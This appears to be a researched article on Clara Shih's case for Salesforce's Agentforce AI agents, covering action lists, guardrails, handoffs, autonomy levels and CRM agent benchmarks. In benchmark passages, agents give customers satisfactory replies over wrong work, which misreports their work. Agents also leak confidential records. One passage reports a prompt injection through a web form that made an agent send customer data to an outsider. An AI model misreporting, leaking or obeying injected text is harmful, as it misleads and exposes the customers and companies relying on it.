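# Clara Shih on autonomous AI agents, guardrails and Salesforce Agentforce

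## Why Shih said businesses would move from copilots to agents

Clara Shih was chief executive of Salesforce AI, the business software company's artificial intelligence division, from May 2023 to November 2024. In September 2024 she helped present Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building and running AI agents. She argued that year that businesses would move from using AI mainly to draft text to letting it carry out work, within limits each company set.

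Shih joined Salesforce in 2006 and, according to TIME, led the team that built its app platform. She left in 2009 to start Hearsay Systems, which helps banks and insurers use social media without breaking their industries' rules, and returned in 2020. She was running Service Cloud, Salesforce's customer service products, when the company created the AI post for her. In an interview that Salesforce (2023) published that May, she already listed autonomous agents among her teams' prototypes. She left for Meta about two months after the Agentforce launch, a departure covered in The Letter Two's *Salesforce Emphasizes Bench Strength as it Navigates Agentforce Future*.

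Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep customer records and which their sales, service and marketing staff use for much of their daily work. *Marc Benioff has declared a ‘hard pivot’ to autonomous AI agents* (Goldman, 2024) put Salesforce's annual revenue at $38 billion and its workforce at 75,000. Benioff, a cofounder and the chief executive, made many of the more emphatic claims about agents in 2024.

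A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write prose. A copilot is an assistant that runs on such a model. It drafts, answers or suggests when a person prompts it, but the person takes any action. An AI agent also runs on a language model, but it breaks a goal into steps and carries them out with the tools a company gives it. If a customer wanted to return a pair of shoes, a copilot would draft a reply for a service representative to check and send, while an agent would look up the purchase, process the return and tell the customer without a representative's help.

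### The 2024 launches

Salesforce had sold AI under the Einstein name since 2016, at first for prediction (Goldman, 2024, *Salesforce’s AI chief says the company uses its Einstein products internally*). It added a chatbot built on a language model in March 2023, and then a copilot. Early in 2024, Shih said in CXOTalk's *Practical AI for the Enterprise* that Salesforce would release its Copilot and a Copilot Studio on 29 February.

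*Meet Einstein Service Agent* (2024), Salesforce's announcement of 17 July, called the product the company's "first fully autonomous AI agent". The shoe return above is an example from that announcement. The product was then in pilot. In August Salesforce announced two more agents, both for sales teams. The Einstein SDR (sales development representative) Agent answers enquiries from possible buyers, handles their objections and books meetings for human sellers. The Einstein Sales Coach Agent plays a buyer so that a seller can rehearse a pitch.

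On 12 September, Salesforce brought all of this together under the name Agentforce. Its launch release (Salesforce, 2024) described a set of ready-made agents and tools for customers to build their own. The service and sales agents were due to become generally available on 25 October, at prices starting from $2 per conversation. Some parts of the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which interprets requests and plans how to handle them, would not arrive until February 2025. Dreamforce, the company's annual customer conference in San Francisco, opened on 17 September with a keynote by Benioff in which Shih explained the platform. When Agentforce went on general sale, GeekWire noted that Anthropic had just released a way for its Claude model to control computers and that Microsoft had announced its own agents.

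### Shih's argument

The fullest version of Shih's case is in *Inside Agentforce*, an article Salesforce published to accompany the launch. It sorts AI into three waves. The first, predictive AI, forecasts from past data and can suggest a salesperson's next step with a prospect, much as a streaming service recommends a film. The second, generative AI, writes new material, such as a sales email, but needs a person to prompt it. The third is agents, which can work through a multi-part project without a person overseeing every step.

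The three-wave scheme is more Salesforce's than Shih's. The article attributes it to the company, Benioff used the phrase "third wave" in both the release and his keynote, and TechRadar's *Dreamforce 2024* (2024) reports that Adam Evans, a senior vice president of product, went through the waves on the conference's second day. Shih herself is quoted describing a shift between two phases: "We're going from content generation and analysis to automating actions."

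In her example, a person in the generative phase might ask a copilot to write an email to a customer. In the agentic phase, the same person can ask the harder question "What should I do with all of my customers?" The right answer may be an email in one case, a phone call in another and a text message in a third. She said an agent breaks the question into steps and then executes each one.

A person using a copilot decides which customer to contact, when, and that email is the right channel. The copilot drafts the message, and the person reads and sends it. With an agent, the person sets a goal, and the software chooses the customers, the channel and the order, then writes and sends the messages. By 2024, predictive AI could already suggest a next step and generative AI could already write the email. Shih described joining the two so that software could act on a recommendation without an employee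 carrying it from one system to the next.

The SDR agent is a narrower example. A company can set it to make its own plan for incoming leads and contact them by itself. When a prospect downloads a white paper from the company's website, no seller has to ask for a draft email.

Shih gave part of her reasoning in July, at a Fortune conference in Park City, Utah. Fortune's *Brainstorm Tech 2024* (2024) records her saying that many companies struggled to get business results from AI even after they had dealt with security and privacy, and that these efforts were expensive. The businesses she spoke to wanted specific outcomes, such as getting every seller to perform like the top 5%. At Dreamforce she added that "enterprise AI is much more than an LLM", in the words of ITdaily's *No Clippy, but Sophie*, and that a language model becomes productive only with a stack of other technology around it.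 She told Goldman that data was the part of that stack that mattered most to Salesforce: "It's a huge advantage to be the trusted guardian and steward of data."

Shih argued that companies pay for results, which come from doing the right thing for the right customer. She said software can do that only if it has the customer's records and can reach the company's working processes, and that in many firms both are already in Salesforce. Any vendor of agents could have made the same argument except for the last point, which is a reason to buy from Salesforce and needs separate evidence.

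*Salesforce Unveils Agentforce* (Keenan, 2024), a trade report on the 12 September press briefing, attributes another reason to Shih: customers do not want to learn how to prompt AI and would rather have it produce results on its own. This fits with everything else she said, but the remark does not appear in the launch release or the company's longer article, so it is weaker evidence of her wording than the email example.

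Her boldest forecast is better supported, since *Dreamforce 2024 Beats the AI, Agentforce Drums* (Teal, 2024) and TechRadar both report her saying on stage that agents would very soon be "as commonplace as apps and web pages". She gave no date.

### From "continuation" to Clippy

Two months before Dreamforce, Shih talked about copilots quite differently from how Benioff would. When the interviewer at the July conference asked when Salesforce would release an agentic system, she named Einstein Service Agent and called it "a continuation of our copilot platform", one that went from "single turn, one chain, to multiple chain orchestration". A single turn is one request and one response, and a chain is a sequence of calls to a model and to other software. Orchestration means that the system can choose among several chains and run them in a suitable order. By this description, an agent is a copilot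 that can handle longer jobs.

Shih also said that Salesforce's own salespeople were using Einstein Copilot to plan their accounts and contact customers, and that AI tools of all kinds had saved the company's staff more than 50,000 hours.

Some of the trade press already saw a sharper change. Mitchell (2024), in *Salesforce Goes All-In on GenAI In Customer Service*, read the July launch as a move from "humans in the loop to humans at the helm", meaning from people approving each output to people directing software that acts alone. Both readings can be right, because employees' role changed a lot even though the technology was continuous.

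Benioff became more critical of copilots over the following weeks. On the earnings call at the end of August, he said that Microsoft's product was not giving customers the accuracy they wanted (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says Microsoft Copilot has disappointed many customers*). The September release contrasted Agentforce with "now-outdated copilots and chatbots". In the keynote that followed, Benioff said, "In some ways, copilots are the new Microsoft Clippy" (Constellation Research, 2024, *Salesforce Dreamforce 2024*). Clippy was an animated paper clip in Microsoft Office in the 1990s, and users loathed it for its unwanted advice. According to ITdaily, Benioff also said that customers wanted to skip the copilot step.

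Benioff, and Salesforce in its release, claimed that copilots had failed. But Shih's statements treat the copilot as an earlier stage with a narrower use, and her remark about prompting in Keenan's report is the closest she comes to attacking it. An executive vice president for the AI platform, quoted in Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2024* (2024), also differed from Benioff, expecting chatbots, copilots and agents to serve businesses together, "all of them operating as one".

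Shih's July description fits what happened to the product better than Benioff's does. Salesforce kept Einstein Copilot but renamed it Agentforce and described it as upgraded, now able to build a plan and take action. TechTarget's *Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot AI battle heats up* called this a rebranding and noted that Benioff began criticizing Microsoft after his own company had dropped the word "copilot". The copilot that Shih had promised for the end of February was then little more than six months old. Martin Schneider, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought the change might surprise customers who were still getting started with AI, and that Salesforce "might be moving too fast here".

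### Microsoft's reply and other doubts

In response, Jared Spataro, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI at work, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company was "hearing something quite different" from its customers. He said that the number of Copilot customers had risen 60% in a quarter and that daily users had more than doubled. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Microsoft, nearly 60% of Fortune 500 companies used Copilot. Benioff cited a survey of 132 IT leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which only 6% had finished a Copilot pilot and were moving to wide adoption (Fortune, 2024).

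These figures are consistent, because a company with a few hundred licences counts as a user of Copilot even though it may be years from giving it to everyone. They suggest that Copilot was spreading quickly among companies but reaching only some of the employees in each, a much better result than the failure Benioff described. They don't show whether agents would do better.

The comparison was uneven because, as TechTarget noted, Microsoft's copilots serve office work in general, while Salesforce's tools are for sales, service and marketing. Rebecca Wettemann, founder of the research firm Valoir, told TechTarget that she could confirm some of Benioff's claims, including that copilots did not work very well and that few customers were deploying them yet. She also treated the attack as ordinary Dreamforce marketing. Microsoft was adding agents to Copilot, which Benioff called "panic mode"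 in a post reported by ITPro. He accused Microsoft of rebranding Copilot as agents, although Salesforce had renamed its own copilot only weeks before.

Salesforce had little early evidence that a firm with a working copilot should move to agents. Its best launch example was the publisher Wiley, where case resolution rose by more than 40%, but the comparison was with Wiley's old chatbot, so it supports only replacing chatbots with agents. Heathrow Airport did have a working copilot. Its director of marketing and digital, Peter Burns, told Goldman that Einstein Copilot was already helping contact centre staff with suggested responses and call summaries. Heathrow was also testing Agentforce and planned to bring it into some of its booking and service systems over a year or two. It was adding agents to a copilot it found useful, which largely fits Shih's July description.

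Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC Capital, was more skeptical of Salesforce than of agents. A week before the launch, he told Goldman that the company had made big claims about AI but had yet to deliver on them. He partly accepted Shih's point about data, agreeing that it gave an incumbent a head start, but he said the incumbent still had to rethink how it did things. He expected customers to keep Salesforce and buy an extra tool from a younger AI company, and he thought that in five years there might be a new CRM system built directly on OpenAI's models. If he was right, businesses could move to agents as Shih said they would, and Salesforce could still lose out to newer companies.

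Salesforce had strong reasons to want people to believe that businesses would move to agents. By May 2024 its shares had fallen 16%, and it had missed revenue expectations for the first time since 2006. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued in a blog post that AI would leave no incumbent in sales software safe. Benioff mentioned Agentforce 39 times on the August earnings call. Salesforce also had a pricing incentive, since a vendor that charges by the conversation earns more as customers hand over more work, whatever the size of their staff. *Marc Benioff blasts Microsoft’s Copilot AI tool as the next ‘Clippy’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that Microsoft charged $30 a month for each Copilot user. That would buy fifteen Agentforce conversations at list price. Doug Henschen of Constellation Research expected customers to experiment and to want more information about costs before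 committing at scale.

Benioff sometimes acknowledged the risk. "We are making a bit of a gamble here," he told reporters at Dreamforce in September. His targets also changed. In August he told Goldman that he wanted tens of thousands of customers live by January, but at Dreamforce, according to ITdaily, he was aiming for thousands by 1 February.

In late November, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, a Salesforce president and technology chief, told The Letter Two that "agents" had already replaced "copilots" in everyday conversation. The same article reported that more than 100,000 companies were creating agents on Microsoft's platform.

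## What an agent may see and do

At the press briefing before the September launch, Shih listed five attributes of an Agentforce agent: a role, data, actions, guardrails and a channel. According to No Jitter's *Salesforce Debuts Einstein Successor Agentforce*, she said that this "sounds like a lot" but that customers already had all these pieces in Salesforce.

The role is the agent's job. Shih's examples included salespeople, customer support reps, marketers and wealth advisers. A role limits the agent to one kind of work and sets the goals it plans for, such as closing deals.

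Data means the records the agent can read. Shih mentioned orders and support tickets, as well as call transcripts, Slack conversations, emails and videos. A company's employees don't all see the same records, and she wanted similar restrictions on agents, which would prevent an agent from disclosing records it can't open.

Actions are the operations the agent can carry out, such as issuing a refund under a retailer's rules or upgrading a phone subscription. An action may be a Flow, an automation that staff build on screen. It may also be code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language, or a request sent through MuleSoft, Salesforce's product for connecting to other systems. A person assigns the actions to the role.

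The guardrails Shih listed were the Einstein Trust Layer, defences against prompt injection (text that smuggles commands to the model), monitoring, and any business rules the company had already built into Salesforce. The channel is how people reach the agent, for instance by phone, text message or Slack. Shih presented it as a matter of customers' preferences, but it also affects security, because the ways of checking a customer's identity differ between channels, as Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* explains.

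### Choosing from an approved list

"You don't want the agent making up their own actions," Shih said at the briefing. The agent was to look at which Flows, Apex code and MuleSoft calls the company allowed, and at what had worked before. No Jitter adds that an agent can do only what it has "explicit authority" to do. That phrase is the reporter's paraphrase, but it follows closely from what Shih said.

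The language model still works out what the customer wants, picks an action from the list, fills in details such as the order number and writes the reply. It cannot add actions to the list. A model without a refund action cannot issue a refund, though it can still tell a customer that one is on its way.

Shih's point about proven workflows is weaker than it sounds, because companies built many of them for employees, who also knew when not to use them. Even if a Flow has issued refunds correctly for ten years, that is little evidence that a model will run it for the right customer.

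In her July interview with Fortune, Shih had made a more general argument for limiting agents. The interviewer suggested that confining AI to one part of a business could build trust, since nobody would ask a sales tool to plan a child's birthday party. "Trust is contextual," Shih replied. A sales manager wants to know whether to trust the AI on which customers to call this quarter, while the head of a contact centre wants to know whether it can answer the easier questions and leave staff the complex ones. Shih thought it was easier to build AI for specific tasks like these than to build one that can do "absolutely everything".

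Her reason was that a company has a record of how such jobs turned out. It knows which sales calls and marketing campaigns worked, and can put those examples in the prompt or use them to train the model further. A narrow job is also easier to test, though she didn't mention this. A retailer can collect most of the ways people ask to return a sweater, but nobody can list everything people might ask a general assistant. Narrow jobs can still be hard, though, and customer service has turned out to be one of the harder ones.

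### A return at Saks

Salesforce's main demonstration in September 2024 featured Sophie, an agent for the department store Saks Fifth Avenue. Salesforce staff, not Shih, presented a version in which a customer calls to say that his new cashmere sweater is too tight.

The Atlas Reasoning Engine first chooses a topic, such as order management. (Salesforce has called topics "subagents" since April 2026.) Kharrat and van Leuken, the Agentforce product managers who wrote Salesforce's current guide to controlling agents, explain that a language model compares the customer's message with each topic's name and short description. If no topic fits, the request goes to a hidden "off topic" category that has no actions.

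The agent then needs the customer's records. ITdaily reports that Sophie identified the caller by his phone number, found the sweater he had bought on 9 September and used his past purchases to suggest a medium. An agent's access rights determine what it can retrieve. Salesforce tells its customers to rely mainly on object permissions (which types of record an agent can open), field-level security (which fields it can see) and sharing rules (which individual records it can reach). It advises setting these for the agent itself instead of copying an employee's access.

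At the launch, Salesforce said that Atlas refines the request, retrieves data, builds a plan and then refines the plan. Kharrat and van Leuken describe a loop, based on a 2022 research method called ReAct, in which the model reasons about the next step, takes it, looks at the result and reasons again. On each pass it can run an action, ask the customer a question or give an answer. In their example, a customer asks about the warranty on a watch. The agent looks up the order, finds two watches and has to ask which one the customer means, a question it could not have planned before the lookup.

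Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* prints sample code for a refund action. The code counts the days since the order, refuses the return if more than 30 have passed, and otherwise sends a return slip. The customer can't persuade it to make an exception. However, the code takes the order date as an input and never checks it against the order record. If the customer gives a wrong date and the model passes it on, the code will apply the 30-day rule to that date. A company can fix this by having the software fetch the date from the order record.

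Finally, the system keeps a log, which cannot stop a bad refund but helps the company find the cause. In the Saks demonstration, one side of the administrator's screen showed the data Sophie retrieved, its reasoning, the actions it linked together and the instructions that applied. Shih considered this part of the design. In Salesforce's launch article, she said that agents "require guardrails" and that companies have to monitor them to make sure they do what they should.

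The caller also wanted his sweater within two days, but Sophie couldn't arrange it because it had no access to inventory. The presenters added an inventory action through MuleSoft, along with others for finding nearby stores and scheduling a pickup. On the next call, Sophie was able to use the new actions to offer him same-day pickup in San Francisco, which is how Shih said the platform should work.

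In another demonstration, at the Dreamforce keynote, Computer Weekly reports that a customer interested in a designer handbag asked Sophie for style tips for a date. The guardrails barred Sophie from giving fashion advice, so the store's staff, played by actors, took over. Removing an action cannot prevent an agent from giving advice, because advice is only text. Sophie had already given advice on sizing, telling the man with the tight sweater that a medium would give him a "comfortable, relaxed fit". To allow advice on sizing but forbid advice on style, a company has to describe the difference in words and rely on the model to apply it.

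### Limits in software and limits in words

The presenters called such written limits guardrails too. They showed the "scope" of Sophie's order management topic, a plain-English description of the job, and said it would keep the agent to that job. But Salesforce warns in its technical documentation that instructions "do not replace the need for coded business rules". Instructions go into the prompt, so they are "non-deterministic", meaning that the same request can produce different results.

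| Limit | Enforced by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Software | The agent cannot read a field that the company has hidden from it |
| List of actions | Software | Without an inventory action, Sophie cannot check stock |
| Filter | Software | The payments topic stays unavailable until the customer's identity is verified |
| Rule inside an action | Software | No return slip after 30 days |
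| Scope | The model's reading of the prompt | "Never initiate or generate an order or return" |
| Instruction | The model's reading of the prompt | Confirm in-store pickup unless the customer asks for delivery |

The Einstein Trust Layer, which belongs mostly with the software, sits between a company's data and the language model. In February 2024 Shih told CXOTalk that it included grounding, which supplies the model with the company's own records, and masking, which replaces personal details before the model receives them. It also had citations, a toxicity filter and an audit trail. She thought the most important part might be zero retention, meaning the model's provider keeps nothing that Salesforce sends. These features protect data and catch offensive language, but they don't determine whether a customer should get a refund.

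Before Sophie replies, the reasoning engine checks that the answer rests on retrieved information. According to Kharrat and van Leuken, a language model helps make that judgment, and it can be wrong. ITdaily therefore overstated the safeguard when it reported that the Trust Layer would stop Sophie if it made up an answer.

Shih named data masking as one of an Agentforce agent's guardrails in September 2024, but it does not seem to cover agents. Salesforce's training page *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* now describes data masking for language models as "currently disabled". *Salesforce Einstein Trust Layer*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, reproduces a Salesforce help page that marks masking as not included with agents. A company using an agent without masking depends more on access rights and on the provider keeping its promise to retain nothing.

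### The wrong permitted action

Access rights and action lists limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't ensure that it chooses well within those limits. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a test in which an agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The agent called an allowed action and sent the customer a suitable reply, but the customer's loyalty balance came to 310 points instead of 155.

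Salesforce's researchers had begun to measure such failures the year before. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) set up two fictional companies in Salesforce's software, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, with about 84,000 synthetic records between them. It tested agents on 4,280 queries, most of them covering 19 kinds of work in sales, service and pricing, such as routing a support case or spotting an invalid product configuration on a quote. The agents could search the records but not change them. In the multi-turn version, a second language model played the customer and gave out information gradually, so the agent had to ask for what it needed.

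The best of the nine models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 58% of the single-turn tasks at the consumer company and 54% at the other. In multi-turn conversations, its completion rates fell to 30% and 35%. It did best at following set workflows, the skill closest to what Shih had described, completing at least 83% of those tasks in a single turn but only 40% and 54.5% when it had to get information from the customer. The researchers reviewed 20 of its failed conversations and found that in nine, the agent never obtained all the information it needed.

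The agents did worse on confidentiality. Huang and colleagues asked them for other customers' personal details, internal sales figures and unpublished company rules, which they should have refused to give. With the standard prompt, no model refused more than 3% of the time. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to decline, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate in the single-turn test rose from 0.4% to 24%, but its success rate on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. One small OpenAI model's refusal rate reached 63%, while that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick barely changed.

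Salesforce responded that the study had tested "generic LLM agents" without the context that its own platform provides. That is a fair limit on the results, which don't measure Agentforce's performance, but it also makes them useful evidence about the design. These agents could open the confidential records, and only a written instruction restricted them from disclosing the contents. If a company removed the agent's access, it would not need the model to refuse. Shih was right to restrict the data, and anyone who relies on a prompt instead should expect leaks.

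Permissions cannot solve the whole problem, because an agent needs some customer data to be useful. In 2025, security researchers showed that instructions hidden in a web enquiry form could make Agentforce send customer data to an outsider. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses its agents could use.

The models in CRMArena-Pro are now old, and newer ones do much better on this kind of work. Banerjee and colleagues, also at Salesforce, published results for sixteen systems in October 2026. Their 555 tasks require agents to change records as well as read them, and the agent gets one limited set of tools at a time, much as it would within an Agentforce topic. To pass a task, it must satisfy every check that applies, including checks on its actions, the final state of the records and what it told the customer. Scores ranged from 64% to 84%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring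 highest. These scores can't be compared directly with those from CRMArena-Pro in 2025 because the tasks differ too much.

The four systems the researchers examined would have scored about 11 percentage points higher if judged by their replies alone. In those extra cases, the customer got a satisfactory message but the work behind it was wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also inconsistent. It averaged 85.5% over three runs but passed only 78% of the tasks in all three.

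The figures for tasks with explicit prohibitions are the most relevant to Shih's design. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91% of trials but completed the task correctly in only 67%, compared with 82% for tasks without prohibitions. In nearly three quarters of the failures, the agent broke no prohibition but got something else wrong, so tighter permissions would not have helped those customers.

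Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas, with an average score of 56% and a best score of 68%. Shih had given answering customers' easier questions as an example of a job narrow enough to trust to an agent. Some customer questions surely are easy, but a company has to find out which ones before it hands them to an agent.

### Agent Script

Salesforce introduced Agent Script, its own answer to unreliable instructions, at the next Dreamforce in October 2025. Constellation Research's *Salesforce Bets on the Rise of the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes it as a language in which customers specify the actions an agent must take, while leaving the agent free to adapt elsewhere.

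Until then, companies could set the steps inside an action, but the model still chose which action to run and when. Companies could state an order in the instructions, or use filters to block one action until another had finished. Kharrat and van Leuken advise adding words such as "mandatory", "strictly enforced" and "zero tolerance" to important instructions, but such wording does not guarantee that the model will follow them.

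With Agent Script, a company can require an identity check before the model produces any text and send customers down different paths based on a value in their records. In one of the guide's examples, the software automatically approves a loan for a VIP customer and starts a credit check for everyone else. The model only explains the outcome, so it cannot approve the wrong person. It still interprets requests and writes replies between the fixed steps, so it can misunderstand someone or explain a decision badly.

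In the 2024 sales pitch, the presenters of the Saks demonstration told programmers that they could leave "if then else" decision trees behind and do everything in natural language. Agent Script brought if and else back. Customers can still describe the logic in plain English, but the software converts it into a script that the agent follows.

The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, in that report, as quoted by The Decoder. According to Longport, Salesforce's technology chief, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, said that models began to omit instructions when given more than eight. The home security company Vivint, which used Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers,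 had told the agent to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but sometimes no survey went out. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with a software trigger.

Salesforce denied that it had lost faith in the models. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company had said from the start that "the LLM alone is not sufficient". Shih's remarks in 2024 support this claim. Thattai also said that a model could reason less consistently as a process grew more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Even so, Salesforce had stopped recommending written instructions for steps that must happen every time.

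Shih's central idea, the approved list of actions, remained in place through all this. Agent Script extends it by also setting the order in which an agent must take those actions. This creates extra work for companies, and Kharrat and van Leuken warn that too much scripting will turn an agent back into a chatbot. They recommend scripts for authentication, payments and legal disclosures. For other work, they suggest starting with looser controls, watching the logs, and adding scripts where the agent skips steps or invents details. Some customers will therefore encounter these failures before a company adds scripts to address them.

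## When an agent hands over to a person, and how much autonomy it gets

A list of approved actions limits what an agent can do, but a company still has to decide how much of that work the agent may finish without a person. Shih explained this choice by comparing agents with self-driving cars. In Salesforce's launch article, she said that level zero might mean no assistance, level one "light assistance" and level five "full assistance or autonomy", and that businesses could think of autonomous AI "in much the same way".

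Shih didn't describe levels two to four or say where Agentforce belonged. Those middle levels are the most useful part of the comparison because they are where a driver stops driving and becomes the backup.

The levels of driving automation come from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines them by the roles that a car's designers give to the driver and the system, including who takes over when the system can't continue. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains them in plainer language.

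| Level | What the system does | Who takes over if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary emergency help | The driver, who is driving throughout |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who is responsible throughout |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who is responsible throughout |
| 3 | Drives in some conditions | The driver, when the system asks |
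| 4 | Drives within a limited area or set of conditions | The system, which brings the car to a safe state |
| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | The system |

In *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, a presentation of work by Ford and five other carmakers, Levasseur Tellis separates the top three levels of driving automation with two yes-or-no tests. A level 3 feature relies on the driver to take over when something goes wrong. A level 4 feature doesn't, but it works only within a limited scope. A level 5 feature has neither restriction.

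Sophie, the Saks agent, fails both tests for level 5, because it handled only certain kinds of request and offered to transfer the caller to a person when it couldn't speed up the sweater delivery. It is at level 3 by the carmakers' tests. This is an inference from the driving definitions, since neither Shih nor Salesforce gave Agentforce a level. SAE applies its levels to whichever feature is running at the time, so one agent could similarly be at level 3 for exchanges and much lower for large refunds.

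A level 4 agent would still have a narrow job, but nobody would need to be ready to take over. If it couldn't complete a return at three in the morning, it would leave the order unchanged, open a case and tell the customer when to expect a reply.

Level 3 is harder to build than it looks because, as Tellis notes, the car must detect that it is nearing its limits early enough for an inattentive driver to take over, and getting the driver's attention back "requires invention". A service agent has more time, since a customer can wait a minute, but it must also recognise when it can't handle a request. The employee who takes over hasn't been following the conversation, so Agentforce passes on a summary, the customer's details and recommended next steps, according to No Jitter.

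### Other ways to rank autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They place copilots at the operator level, where the user directs the work and calls on the AI for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or permission for something consequential. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but has no other control.

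They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it could run all day without supervision. In these terms, Shih's approved list limits an agent's agency and a handoff limits its autonomy.

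The scheme fits customer service awkwardly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request. When a shopper asks Sophie for a refund, the user is the shopper, not the employee who might approve it. An agent that checked every step with the shopper would rank low on autonomy even if nobody at the store saw what it was doing. The driving comparison has a similar weakness, because a driver wants to avoid a crash but a shopper has no reason to stop a refund that is too large.

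Scales of this kind predate self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng's levels, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Salesforce later published a scale that runs in the opposite direction, with the top level giving the agent the least freedom. Kharrat and van Leuken describe its six levels of control, which rise from a model choosing actions without instructions to Agent Script.

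Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue against "fully autonomous" agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent choosing from a company's approved actions is closer to what they call a multi-step agent, where people decide which functions exist and the system decides which to use, and when. Their argument is therefore a less direct objection to Shih's position than it sounds. They thought systems that kept some human control offered a better balance of benefit and risk.

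Their broader argument does apply to Shih. They found that risks to people grow as users give up more control, which is a reason to want evidence before each step up her scale. They also warn that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is right most of the time.

### From human in the loop to self-service

After the Dreamforce keynote, Charlie Mitchell of the trade site CX Today wrote that Salesforce had pivoted from "human in the loop" copilots, whose output a person approves, to "human at the helm" bots. He pointed out that Benioff had called many existing AI products "very confident liars" in March.

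Shih had described a slower route at the press briefing the week before. She said companies in "very conservative regulated industries" often began with the human-in-the-loop uses that Salesforce already offered. Once they saw good results, she said, "those workflows will graduate to the customer self service agent".

A bank, for instance, might start by having AI draft replies to questions about card fees, which employees check and send. If the drafts are good, the bank lets an agent answer those questions directly, while employees still check drafts about mortgages. The bank decides separately for each kind of work when the agent can act without review. Shih presented this as a choice customers were making, and she didn't say that Salesforce required it.

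She also didn't say what counts as good results, how many cases a company should collect, or whether a workflow that gets worse should go back to human approval. The obvious measure is the share of drafts that employees send unchanged, but that share may be high because employees have stopped reading the drafts carefully. Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping" and list it as an open problem for agents that act with approval. A bank could test for it by having a second employee check a random sample of sent replies.

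Even honest approvals don't fully test a self-service agent, because customers leave out details that an employee would know to supply. Huang and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply once the agent had to obtain information through conversation.

Salesforce (2025) recommends expanding an agent's job gradually in its implementation guide, using a fictional medical device maker called Makana as the example. The first version of Makana's agent answers questions in English about one glucose monitor, and it can look up, summarise and create support cases. The second covers more monitoring products, more languages and comments on cases. Only the third can change a case's status. Makana's agent deals with customers from the start, so the plan expands what the agent does, whereas Shih's route removes the need for a person's approval. Makana's plan has no step for taking a task away from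 the agent.

Feng and colleagues propose something closer to a rule for withdrawing autonomy. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. A bank that followed the same rule internally would retest its card-fee agent after switching models or letting it waive fees. To find an agent's level, testers first run it alone, then have people give it more and more help until it reaches a target score. The amount of help it needs determines its level. This defines "good results" as reaching the target score, although somebody still has to choose that score.

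In Salesforce's *AI’s Human Factor* (2025), Rob Katz, the company's responsible AI co-lead, said that people would not be in the loop "for every single intermediary decision", such as two agents comparing calendars, but would stay in it for legal and similarly significant decisions. He added that Salesforce's usage policy bars customers from high-risk uses unless a person makes the final decision.

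### Handing over when confidence drops

Shih told the September briefing that an agent's work should pass "seamlessly" to a person whenever the agent's confidence score fell, and gave this as a reason customers were choosing Agentforce. A confidence score is an estimate of how likely the agent's answer or action is to be right.

Listeners could have concluded that Agentforce already had such a score, but Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, had just described it as still to come. The AI Economy's *Salesforce’s Agentforce* quotes him saying there was "going to be an opportunity for adding confidence values", which would let an agent escalate a task to a human supervisor. No Jitter also wrote about the score in the future tense.

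Salesforce's later instructions use other triggers for a handoff. *The Art of the Handoff*, a guide to its voice agents, says that by default an agent transfers a caller who explicitly asks for a person. The software assigns the request to an "Escalation" topic and starts the transfer at once, skipping any instructions in the topic, so the agent can't collect an email address or open a case first.

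A company that wants more control can change a setting and write its own conditions, such as escalating only after the caller has given an email address or only after the agent has created a case. The 2025 implementation guide suggests triggering escalation by "keywords, language, or requests" and stating the triggers clearly in the agent's instructions. It never mentions a confidence score, though Salesforce may offer a confidence trigger elsewhere.

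Supervisors can also watch conversations live. UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors* describes an action that lets an agent flag a conversation for a supervisor. The company again writes the criteria into the instructions. The model has to interpret all of these written conditions, which has weaknesses that Salesforce later tried to fix with Agent Script.

Even a simple transfer can go wrong. Joaquin Orbe, a user on Salesforce's training forum, reported that his agent finished a task and offered to transfer the customer, but nothing happened when the customer answered "yes" or "ok". The transfer worked only when the customer typed "escalate".

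### When an agent should act

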